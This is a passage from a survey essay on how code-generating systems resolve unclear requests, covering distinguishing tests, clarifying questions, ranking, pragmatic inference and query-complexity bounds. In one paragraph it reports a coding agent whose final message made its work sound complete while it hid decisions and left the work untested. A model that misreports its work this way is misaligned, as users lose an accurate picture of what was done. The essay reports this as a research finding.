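| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

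Selecting the question and asking for outputs instead of confirmations each raised GPT-4o-mini's score on APPS by about 12 points. On HumanEval, the model's scores with the four kinds of question differed by not much more than the standard errors of about 2 points. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for more capable models. Their HumanEval results support this, but on APPS selection helped GPT-4o-mini more than it helped the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

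Clarifying what the user meant accounts for only part of the improvement. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a model may fail on a clear request because the instructions are too complex for it, and that a few worked examples in the prompt may then help it write better code. TiCoder's questions likewise remove buggy programs as well as programs based on the wrong reading of the request, so these scores don't show how much each effect contributes.

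The method also needs many more calls to the model than asking a question directly. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider the extra computation less important than the user's time, which seems reasonable for a short function. Running every candidate is harder to justify when the candidates are whole applications.

### Tests from current models

Lahiri argues that approving tests is more useful now that people often accept an agent's code without reading it. In his example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share, and rejects a test in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. The rejection shows that the program should return each shared element only once. But his evidence for asking users such questions is the 2024 paper by Fakhoury and colleagues. The newest models in the experiments above are from 2024, and TiCoder's gains were generally smaller for models that scored higher without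 it, so these figures are a poor guide to how much current models would gain.

*ExPairT-LLM* (2025) has a language model judge the outputs on distinguishing inputs instead of the user. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) replaces the inputs with multiple-choice questions about general behaviour.

More recently, *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents based on six recent frontier models write test suites for 165 open-source applications from descriptions alone. On average, 88% of their tests were valid, meaning that the reference implementation passed them. But even the best agent's suites caught only 55% of the deliberately broken versions of the applications, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. The agents were much better at writing the applications themselves, and their implementations passed up to 93% of the reference tests.

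A user asked to approve these tests would mostly say "pass", and a wrong program could easily go undetected. TiCoder is less exposed to this problem than an agent that writes one suite and stops, because it generates many tests and can pick one that some of its programs pass and others fail. It still depends on the model generating such a test.

A model that finds a useful input may still get the expected output wrong. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave agents a specification, the code repository and a reference implementation, and asked them to write checks for the specified behaviour. None of the four agents wrote faithful checks on more than 63% of the tasks. Even when the agents received scenarios that exposed a violation, three of them wrote checks that accepted most of the violations. If models struggle this much to state what should happen in a given scenario, it makes sense to have the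 user supply the output, at least when it is short.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after the code tend to repeat its assumptions, so both can follow the same misreading of an unclear request. By default, TiCoder doesn't show the model any code when it writes tests. When Lahiri and colleagues included one of the sampled programs, pass@1 after one question fell from 70.7% to 67.2% on MBPP but rose from 55.3% to 59.6% on HumanEval. A test that repeats a misreading lets the wrong program pass when an agent checks its own work, but it is still useful to show to a user, who can reject it.

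Asking for approval only works if the user looks at the test. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), developers can accept, reject or amend suggested tests before the agent writes them, but the step is optional. The user study for *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared a coding assistant called Aporia with Claude Code. Most participants (11) said they did not always engage with the test suites from either assistant. One had told Claude Code to write tests and then "didn't really look at the tests". TiCoder asks about one test at a time, which might hold people's attention better than a finished suite. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, to see how many interruptions it takes to keep wrong expected outputs out of the suite.

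## Asking questions in words

The answer to a question in words can settle the output for many inputs at once, while approving a test settles it for only one. *Large Language Models Should Ask Clarifying Questions to Increase Confidence* (2023) gives the example of a user who requests a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The model writes a first version, then lists questions about the request and the code. The top question is about negative input, which the request doesn't mention, and the user's reply covers every negative number.

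Questions in words can also cover differences between programs that don't affect their output. One program might remove duplicates from a list by comparing every pair of items, and another by keeping a record of the values it has seen. On a million different items, the first makes about 500 billion comparisons and the second about a million look-ups. Both return the same list on every input, so no distinguishing input exists, and a user who cares about speed has to state that preference in words.

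Larger projects contain many choices of this kind. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent's final message made the job sound complete, but the agent had left several decisions for the user to discover. It had added a new public name to the library, changed the documentation and written no test for the new behaviour. Brotli support also needed a newer version of another package than Requests required. It would be hard to ask about any of these decisions by showing an input and an output.

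The difficulty is deciding which of the many possible questions deserve the user's time.

### Early attempts

*Python Code Generation by Asking Clarification Questions* (Li, Mesgar and colleagues, 2022) introduces CodeClarQA, a dataset of 19,368 short descriptions paired with code from data-science notebooks. Its clarifying questions are about calls to library functions. For each important call in the code, the method compares the function's documentation with the description. If no part of the documentation is similar enough to any part of the description, the method treats the call as unmentioned and fills in a question template to ask about it. For the description "Confusion Matrix for the Best Model", one question is whether the user wants to call anything related to "predict" and, if so, which function. Such questions only help users who know the library.

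Li and colleagues gave PLBART, a small model trained on code, the right questions and answers, and the share of its outputs that exactly matched the reference code rose from 12.00% to 18.03%. They call this a proof of concept because the answers contain function names from the reference code. When their system had to choose the questions itself, the share was 7.92%, lower than with no questions. The system's top five questions included only 26% of the right ones. This version of PLBART had also trained on examples that came with every answer it needed, so it was poorly prepared for missing answers.

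ClarifyGPT, by Mu and colleagues, finds its questions by running code:

1. The model writes some test inputs. Small edits, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, turn these into many more.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If the programs give identical outputs, ClarifyGPT returns one of them and asks nothing.
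4. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
5. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

As in TiCoder, the system looks for an input on which sampled programs disagree, but here the user never sees it.

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid pointless questions. They compared ClarifyGPT with GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks about every request. Given a request for a function named comb_sort, GPT-Engineer asked five questions, including which programming language to use, although the request already contained a line of Python. ClarifyGPT asked only whether to sort in ascending or descending order.

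ClarifyGPT asked clarifying questions on 140 of the 427 MBPP tasks, with an average of 2.85 questions for each of those tasks. When people answered, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. With simulated answers it reached 78.69%, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer. These results date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

ClarifyGPT's results are also hard to apply to ordinary users. The ten participants saw each task's unit tests next to the questions, and the simulated user had the tests too, so their answers could pass information from the tests to the model. The gains also depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompts. With three examples in each prompt, GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%, but without any examples it reached only 68.59%.

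### Ambiguity or error

Mu and colleagues assume that programs written for the same request will behave alike if the request is clear and differently if it is not, but either assumption can be wrong.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found that models often write programs that behave the same way even when the request is unclear. They took deliberately unclear versions of MBPP tasks and had three models each write ten programs per task. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way. This also happens with some original MBPP tasks. One task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. The models consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer.

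Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% for the original requests. By the end of the dialogues, the sampled programs agreed with one another on every task, but on 48.7% of the tasks they were wrong. This is partly because the system can ask only about differences among its own samples. If two wrong programs differ on an edge case, it asks about the edge case and misses the larger mistake.

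The opposite failure happens when a sampled program has a bug. Suppose a user clearly asks to keep the first copy of each value in the original order, and one of the programs drops the last item of its result. On [3,1,3,2], it returns [3,1] while the others return [3,1,2]. ClarifyGPT would treat the request as unclear and have the model look for an ambiguity that explains the difference. The user might then have to say whether the last item belongs in the result, even though the request already made that clear.

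Richter and Papadakis therefore interpret disagreement as a sign that the model is uncertain, either because the request is unclear or because the model has misunderstood it. Yang and colleagues found that their models disagreed more often on unclear requests, and they consider disagreement a useful signal of ambiguity. These views are compatible, since disagreement can be higher on average for unclear requests without reliably showing whether any one request is unclear.

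*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) offers a general way to separate the two causes. It adds different clarifications to the same input and examines the model's answers under each. In symbols, with X for the input, C for the clarification and Y for the answer,

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + H(Y | X, C).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the model has a clarification. The term before it is the uncertainty that the clarification removes, which estimates the ambiguity.

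Suppose a model writes many programs to "remove the duplicates". Half turn [3,1,3,2] into [3,1,2] and half turn it into [1,3,2], which is one bit of uncertainty. The model then writes one group of programs with the added instruction to keep the first copy, and another with the instruction to keep the last. If every program in the first group returns [3,1,2] and every program in the second returns [1,3,2], the whole bit came from ambiguity in the request. If each group still splits in half, the whole bit came from the model's unreliability.

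### Testing a question before asking it

CONTRA makes a similar comparison for one question at a time. It starts from a list of possible questions, so it doesn't need the first programs to disagree. In each round, the model suggests questions once with the current list and once from the request alone, then merges any that overlap. This stops after two rounds in a row add nothing new, or at a fixed limit. The model then writes two plausible answers to each question. The answers should fit the request and differ only on the point in question.

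CONTRA keeps a question only if it passes three checks, including relevance and resolution. A question passes the relevance check if it concerns behaviour that the task requires and the choice between its two answers would change that behaviour. It fails the resolution check if the request already contains the answer. To reject a question on this ground, the model must cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

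For the third check, the model writes three programs under each of the two answers, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs in a group return it. The question passes if the two groups have different stable outputs on at least one input.

The table shows how this might work when the question is which copy of a duplicate to keep. The third program in the first group has the bug that drops the last item.

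| Input | Programs told to keep the first copy | Programs told to keep the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| [3,1,3,2] | [3,1,2], [3,1,2], [3,1] | [1,3,2], [1,3,2], [1,3,2] |
| [1,1,2] | [1,2], [1,2], [1] | [1,2], [1,2], [1,2] |

On [1,1,2], the six programs disagree only because of the bug. The vote removes the faulty output, leaving both groups with the stable output [1,2]. On [3,1,3,2], the two groups' stable outputs differ, with [3,1,2] for one and [1,3,2] for the other, so the question passes.

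The vote doesn't remove every error. Suppose the two answers make no real difference on some input, and each program independently has a 20% chance of making the same mistake on it. The six programs would then disagree about 74% of the time, and under ClarifyGPT's rule any disagreement leads to a question. Under CONTRA's rule, the question would wrongly pass on that input about 19% of the time, and each further input gives it another chance to pass. Fang and colleagues note that failing the check doesn't prove that the two answers lead to the same behaviour, since the inputs tested may not include one where the behaviour differs.

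Running programs also can't show whether the user has already answered the question. If a request says to sort in ascending order, a program that sorts in descending order will still give different outputs from one that follows the request. The resolution check has to detect that the request already specifies the order, and this depends on the model interpreting the request correctly.

The last step runs before each turn. The model takes the request, the answers so far and the remaining questions as input, and either picks a question that still needs the user's answer or ends the dialogue. One answer can make several other questions unnecessary.

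### How well the checks worked

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on *ClarifyCodeBench*, their earlier benchmark, which has a "key question" for each detail that the editors deleted. Recall is the share of key questions that a method asks. Precision is the share of its questions that match a new key question, and any question about one of 80 fully specified tasks counts as a miss. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

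The table gives percentages averaged over four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5-mini), with at most five questions per task. In direct prompting, the model decides whether to ask or write code. In Ask-or-Assume, a second agent reviews that decision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.61 | 19.28 | 25.30 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.02 | 23.60 | 27.32 |
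| ClarifyGPT | 16.59 | 28.29 | 20.37 |
| CONTRA | 45.42 | 38.01 | 41.20 |

Only about one in six of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a new key question. CONTRA had the highest F1 with all four models, from 35.36% with GPT-5-mini to 50.49% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It still missed most of the key questions, and more than half of its questions matched none. Some of the unmatched questions may have been reasonable, since the benchmark counts only questions about details that its editors deleted.

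Fang and colleagues also removed one part of CONTRA at a time, using GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.20 | 34.56 | 35.36 |
| No relevance check | 31.27 | 33.91 | 32.54 |
| No resolution check | 26.46 | 32.40 | 29.13 |
| No check by running programs | 28.04 | 38.88 | 32.58 |
| No choice based on earlier answers | 20.96 | 36.72 | 26.69 |

Without the six programs, CONTRA found more key questions but also asked more unnecessary ones. Its F1 fell by less than 3 points and stayed far above the 19.92% that ClarifyGPT scored with the same model. So most of CONTRA's advantage over ClarifyGPT came from listing many questions and having the model judge them, while running code added a modest improvement. Removing the choice based on earlier answers hurt performance the most.

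Asking better questions improved the programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's recall was 36.72%, compared with 15.12% for direct prompting, but pass@1 rose only from 62.50% to 64.63%. ClarifyGPT's pass@1 was 64.02%, two or three tasks better than direct prompting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, pass@1 was 57.32% for CONTRA and 56.10% for direct prompting. Presumably the models often guessed the missing detail correctly without asking, or failed to write a correct program even after asking.

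CONTRA also depends on a capable model. With Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, its F1 was 19.86%, but this was still about twice what Claude Code (9.63%) and OpenHands (10.61%), two complete coding agents, scored with the same model. CONTRA and Claude Code each asked a needless question on 5% of the fully specified tasks, compared with 32.5% for OpenHands.

Writing and running six programs for every candidate question takes a lot of computation. CONTRA-Flash reduces this by picking one question first and checking only that one, moving on to another if it fails. This cut the number of questions checked by between 66% and 96%. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the models but fell to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly below Ask-or-Assume.

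### One choice, two ways to present it

CONTRA asks its questions in words, but it uses distinguishing inputs to decide which questions to keep. It could show the user the input instead. For example, "Should the first or the last copy stay?" offers the same choice as "Should [3,1,3,2] become [3,1,2] or [1,3,2]?", and by the time CONTRA asks the first question, it has already computed everything it needs for the second.

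*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) uses the second form. The model names a point that the request leaves open, writes two programs that should differ only on that point, and looks for an input on which they behave differently. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, the open point might be how to handle a negative radius. With a radius of −2, one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. The user picks a result, and the system keeps the input and result as a test. Mitsui points out that ClarifyGPT discards its distinguishing input after writing the question.

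Mitsui tried this on 40 tasks, each with one deliberately open choice. Each of the two models tested found an input that separated the two reference programs on 37 tasks, but only 34 of one model's tests and 36 of the other's clearly captured the intended choice. Running the programs was useful because models that name the right choice often suggest an input that doesn't show the difference. For example, if the choice is whether a function that finds the smallest number may reorder the list, a model might suggest [3,1,2] and compare the returned values, which are the same either way.

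This equivalence holds only for choices that affect an output. CONTRA's third check would discard the question about the speed of removing duplicates, because the six programs would return the same lists. The check therefore removes some of the questions for which words are most useful.

Fang and colleagues handle such choices separately, in a Claude Code plugin that reviews the agent's finished work. A second model examines the request and the changed code without seeing the agent's report, and lists decisions that the user may want to confirm, including changes beyond the request and work left undone. The plugin writes a distinguishing test only for unresolved choices about how the code should behave. On 40 small changes to six Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 116 of which came only from the second model's review. The evaluation didn't measure how many of these decisions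 developers would have wanted to hear about.

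## Deciding without asking the user

The plugin by Fang and colleagues listed more than six decisions per small change, and few developers would want to answer a question about each. A question interrupts the user, who has to understand it and choose an answer, and the answer may make no difference. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, tried ClarifyGPT's method on a request to swap the case of all letters and replace the vowels. The method produced five questions, four of them irrelevant to how the model might interpret the request.

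A system can also infer much of what it would otherwise ask. It has the request, any examples, often the user's data, and a model that can predict what people usually want. A wrong guess may be easy to correct. If a program keeps the first of each set of duplicates and the user wanted the last, they may notice this in the output and fix it with one more message.

### Ranking the candidates

The oldest approach is to return the most plausible candidate, but plausibility is hard to define. Pu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "Richard Feynman" to become "Mr Feynman". A program that prints "Mr Feynman" on every row fits this example, and penalising fixed text makes such a program less likely to be chosen. But one system with this penalty took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and so turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

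*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) used machine learning to train FlashFill's ranking instead. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. One example was enough for 74% of the tasks. On the rest, the user still had to notice a wrong row and correct it. *Programming by Examples* describes a system that combines ranking with questions about the differences between candidates.

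*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks programs by agreement. It has a language model write both programs and tests, then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, two programs for squaring a number pass the same three tests, so their group scores 6. A third program passes four tests but is alone in its group, which scores 4. CodeT therefore returns one of the first two. This works if correct programs agree with each other and wrong ones fail in different ways.

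With code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, CodeT raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. The model is obsolete, but researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts it to discard invalid tests.

### Why the user chose that example

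People usually choose examples to be informative, and a system can use this. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) explains the idea with three cartoon faces: one bare, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. A speaker can say only "none", "glasses" or "hat". On hearing "glasses", a listener should pick the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat".

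Pu and colleagues apply this reasoning to programs, with h for a program and D for the user's examples. It has three steps, shown here with the faces:

1. A literal listener gives equal probability to everything that fits, so L₀(h | D) is 1/2 for each of the two faces with glasses.
2. A speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would work on the literal listener, so S₁(D | h) ∝ L₀(h | D). For the face with only glasses, the speaker always says "glasses". For the face with both, "hat" would succeed every time and "glasses" half the time, so the speaker says "glasses" with probability 1/3.
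3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from that speaker, so L₁(h | D) ∝ S₁(D | h). The two faces have weights of 1 and 1/3, which gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

In their study, 48 people placed symbols on a grid to describe patterns to a literal "robot" and a pragmatic one. They needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier. Some participants said they could just mark a pattern's corners or boundary for the pragmatic robot, whereas the literal robot also needed to see blank cells. A simpler method may provide much of this benefit. In a simulation, a method with a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols needed 3.8 examples on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic method. The simulation may also have favored the pragmatic method, because the simulated speaker chose examples in the way that method assumes.

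Vaithilingam and colleagues ran a study with 30 people on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. When participants could give only strings that should match, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic system and 51% with the literal one. To make the literal system work, they had to add strings that should not match, which they found mentally demanding.

The exact calculation compares every program with every possible example, so the study used only 350 expressions and 2,047 strings. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) compresses the results into a single ranking of all programs. Using the ranking is orders of magnitude faster than the exact calculation, and it was still more accurate than a literal system when tested with human users. The ranking resembles FlashFill's, but it is derived from a theory of communication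 instead of usage data.

The method helps less when users choose their examples carelessly. Suppose a user could have given any of the three lists in the table of duplicates, and gave only [1,1,2] → [1,2]. Keeping the first copy, keeping the last copy, and removing duplicates then sorting the result would all fit this example. The list [3,1,3,2] would have been a better example for all three programs, so the method leaves them equally likely.

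### A model in the user's place

A system can also find a distinguishing input and have a language model answer the question. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, do this when the system already has the inputs that the program will run on, such as the remaining rows of a spreadsheet. Their method, SYNTRA, works as follows:

1. A small model writes a set of programs, typically 32. SYNTRA drops any that fail the user's examples, runs the rest on the other inputs, and treats programs with identical outputs as one candidate.
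2. It picks the input on which even the least helpful answer would remove the most candidates. In the table of duplicates, that is [3,1,3,2].
3. A second model, ideally a stronger one, sees the request, the input and the candidates' outputs, and chooses an output. SYNTRA removes the candidates that disagree and repeats the process until one remains.

SYNTRA was more accurate than picking a program at random from those that fit the examples. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 82.5% on Playgol, a set of text transformations, and from 64.8% to 72.4% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests.

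The second model has to be good at choosing outputs. Lee and colleagues also tested SYNTRA on the 149 MBPP+ tasks that had both right and wrong candidate programs. A randomly chosen candidate was right 70.6% of the time. SYNTRA was right 85.9% of the time when GPT-4.1 chose the outputs, but only 73.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues suggest asking the user when the model's confidence is low, which would save most of the user's time if that confidence is reliable.

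### Rewriting the request

Sometimes the request already contains the answer and the model overlooks it. Jia and colleagues give an example that is a version of the duplicates problem. The request is to remove "repeating" connections from a graph, and its example shows that every copy of a repeated connection should go. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept one copy. Jia and colleagues' system, SpecFix, changed the request to say "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input." DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the right program every time.

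SpecFix samples 20 programs and groups them by their outputs. If any groups pass all the examples in the request, it chooses the largest of them. Otherwise, it takes a program from the largest group and has the model repair it using the examples. The model then compares the chosen program with the rejected ones and changes the request's wording as little as possible to favour the chosen behaviour. SpecFix keeps the new wording only if the programs written from it agree more with each other and match the examples better.

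This raised pass@1 by 2 to 6 points for three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on HumanEval+, from 82.02% to 87.62%, or 6.8% in relative terms. Used alone, matching the examples gave a gain of 4.2%, while reducing disagreement among the programs gave only 0.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using what the user had already provided, rather than from choosing the most common interpretation.

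### Remembering earlier answers

A coding assistant can also use a user's previous conversations to interpret a request. If someone asks it to "normalize" a column of numbers, they may want the values rescaled to a fixed range or expressed as distances from the mean in standard deviations. Their earlier conversations may show which one they want.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* with simulated users who each left things out in a consistent way. The models saw five finished conversations with a user, then received a new unclear request from the same user. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 60.3% of the tasks in its first reply, up from 24.3% without the history. Across 12 models, the history raised success on the first reply by an average of 15.6 points but success within eight turns by only 6.8, so it mainly saved turns on tasks that the models would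 eventually have solved anyway.

However, the models may have learned little about the particular user. Xu and colleagues also gave three of the models conversations with other users. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first reply.

| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history | Same user's history, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 44.3 |
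| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7 | 34.7 | 46.7 | 51.3 |

For GPT-5.5, other people's conversations helped almost as much as the user's own. Without any history, it presumably asked a question first on nearly every task, so it may have learned from the conversations mainly to attempt an answer sooner. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points more from the user's own history than from other people's, which is better evidence that it learned that user's habits.

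In the last column, a language model first checks whether the history settles the new request. If so, it points the assistant to the most useful conversation; otherwise, it states what remains unclear. This raised GPT-5.5's success on the first reply by 13 points and left its eventual success about the same. Real users are probably less consistent than these simulated ones, whose habits Xu and colleagues deliberately kept stable. For example, someone who wanted standard deviations last month may want a fixed range today.

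### When a question is worth its cost

All of these methods sometimes guess wrong, so a system still needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the chance that its guess is wrong, L the time the user would lose as a result, r the chance that the user's answer repairs the mistake, and c the time the question takes. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L × r > c.

Suppose a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the user's time and asking a question first would certainly prevent it. If the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking saves 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. If the chance is 5%, it saves 1.5 minutes. A question that takes two minutes, including the interruption, is therefore worth asking only in the first case. If the answer would prevent only 30% of mistakes, the question isn't worth asking in that case either, because it would save only 1.8 minutes on average.

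Inference helps by lowering p, the chance of a wrong guess. If remembering earlier conversations reduces p from 20% to 5%, the two-minute question is no longer worth asking.

The time lost to a mistake varies far more than the time it takes to answer a question. A list in the wrong order may take seconds to fix, but a program that deletes every repeated customer record, when it should have kept one of each, could take days to put right if nobody notices for a month. If the mistake would waste 24 working hours, even a 1% chance of it means that a question certain to prevent it would save more than 14 minutes on average. The argument that wrong guesses waste little time therefore assumes that the user notices them quickly, which is less likely when a coding agent doesn't say that it guessed.

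It is also difficult to estimate p, because a model's probabilities for the candidate programs can be badly calibrated.

### Unusual wishes

The main objection to inference is that it returns what is usual. It cannot recover an unusual wish that nothing in the context reveals.

In the earlier request for the product of a number's digits, the user may want to multiply only the odd ones. Ranking and agreement would both favour multiplying all the digits, and a model answering for the user would give 180 for 3526. With no example to contradict this reading, SpecFix could only reword the request to make the reading clearer. Memory would help only if the user had wanted something similar before. The example 3526 → 15 would rule out multiplying all the digits, but the user would have to think of giving it.

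Agreement can also favour a common misreading when the request contains a clue to the intended meaning. One HumanEval task sorts a list in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)", which means the first value plus the last. Four of the sampled programs added up the whole list and three added the two values, and CodeT ranked the larger group first. With the same model, CodeT ranked a wrong program first on 53 of the 164 tasks although a correct one was available. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these failures to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, overlooked edge cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task. Unusual wishes are probably more common among real users than in HumanEval, whose task descriptions were written for a benchmark.

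The rule for when to ask doesn't solve this problem. If every sampled program multiplies all the digits, the system will estimate p as close to zero and ask nothing, although for this user the guess is certainly wrong. Showing the user one ordinary result, such as 3526 giving 180, would help even when that estimate is low. If looking at the result takes five seconds and reliably exposes a mistake that would waste 30 minutes, it is worthwhile whenever the true chance of that mistake is above about 0.3%.

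## How many questions it takes to identify a program

A user may be able to answer a question in five seconds but have to answer many of them before only one program is left. With 1,000 candidate programs, ten yes/no questions can be enough if each splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, but it can take 999 if each answer rules out only one program.

### The fewest possible questions

A yes/no question has two possible answers, so q questions can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. If two candidates lead to the same sequence, the system can't tell which one the user wants. To be sure of identifying any one of N candidates, it therefore needs 2^q ≥ N, or

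q ≥ log₂ N.

If the N candidates are equally likely, the average number of questions can't be lower than log₂ N either.

For the four programs that remove duplicates, the bound is two questions, and two are enough. The system first asks whether [1,2,1] should become [1,2]. The answer is "yes" if the user wants to keep the first copy or sort the result, and "no" if they want to keep the last copy or drop every repeated value. After a "yes", the system asks about [2,1], because sorting changes it to [1,2] and keeping the first copy leaves it unchanged. After a "no", it asks about [1,1], because keeping the last copy gives [1] and dropping every repeated value gives an empty list.

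Fewer questions are needed if each answer is a full output. If an answer can take m different values, the bound becomes log_m N. That is why one typed output for [3,1,3,2] can identify any of the four programs.

The input [3,1,3,2] is a worse choice for yes/no questions. Suppose the system asks whether it should become [3,1,2], then [1,3,2], then [1,2,3], stopping when one program remains. This takes one question if the user wants to keep the first copy, two if they want to keep the last copy, and three otherwise. If the four programs are equally likely, the average is 2.25 questions.

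But if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, in the same order, the average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 questions, which beats the plan that always takes two. No plan can do better, because the average can't fall below the entropy of the prior, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.75 bits here. A good yes/no question therefore divides the probability in half, and it may be one that separates one likely program from all the others.

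### When each answer removes one candidate

*Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) illustrates the best case with threshold rules. Suppose the intended program returns "true" if x is greater than k, where k is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Asking about x = 501 removes half the candidates, whatever the answer. Each later question can remove about half of those left, so ten questions are always enough.

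Now suppose the program returns "true" only if x equals k. There are still 1,000 candidates, so the lower bound is still ten questions. But asking about 501 amounts to guessing that k is 501, and as with guessing a password, a wrong guess removes only one candidate. The system may need 999 questions, and if every k is equally likely, it needs about 500 on average.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves that identifying one of N such rules takes N − 1 questions in the worst case, whatever order they are asked in. Her proof imagines an opponent who has not chosen k in advance and answers "no" as long as at least two candidates remain. Some remaining k is always consistent with all the answers, and each answer removes at most one candidate.

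Programs that make an exception for a single list, such as [7], cause the same trouble. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes a result by Hanneke and Yang showing that such exceptions are the deciding factor in how many questions are needed when programs have yes/no outputs and the system must choose its questions from a fixed pool of inputs. The *star number* is the size of the largest set of inputs where, for each input, some candidate differs from a common base program on that input and no other input in the set.

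Let ε be the share of inputs on which the user will tolerate a wrong output. If the star number is finite, the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε). If it is infinite, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, about as fast as with random examples. The star number of Python programs is infinite because a program can make an exception for any list, so in the worst case choosing questions carefully does little to reduce how many are needed.

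### Asking about a whole program

Angluin's paper studies several kinds of question, which she calls queries. A *membership query* asks whether an item belongs to an unknown set. If the set contains every correct input-output pair, the query asks whether a given output is right for a given input. An *equivalence query* asks whether a whole program is correct. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the program is wrong.

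One equivalence query is enough to identify which of the 1,000 rules of the form "x equals k" is correct, if the system can propose a program outside that list. It can propose a program that always returns "false", for which the only possible counterexample is k itself. If the system has to propose one of the rules, such as "x equals 1", the counterexample may be 1, which eliminates only that rule, so the worst case is still 999 queries.

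The same method works for any list of N candidate programs with yes/no outputs. The system proposes a program that returns, on every input, whatever most of the remaining candidates return. Each counterexample then rules out at least half of those candidates, so the system needs at most log₂ N queries.

Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to identify a regular expression. An expression may match just one string of n binary digits, and finding that string with membership queries alone can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or more than a million for 20 digits. An earlier algorithm by Angluin uses both membership queries and counterexamples to find the right set of strings in time polynomial in the length of the longest counterexample and the size of the smallest deterministic finite automaton that recognises the set.

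Equivalence queries require someone to supply counterexamples, and Angluin acknowledges that it may be unreasonable to expect an expert to answer such queries correctly.

Jha and Seshia add the *distinguishing-input query*. Given a program that fits the examples, the solver searches for a second program that also fits them, and for an input on which the two give different outputs. The user answers one question for each distinguishing input the solver finds.

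### What a perfect teacher would need

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, ask how few examples would be enough if someone who already knew the intended program chose them. For a set of candidates C, they define the *teaching dimension* as

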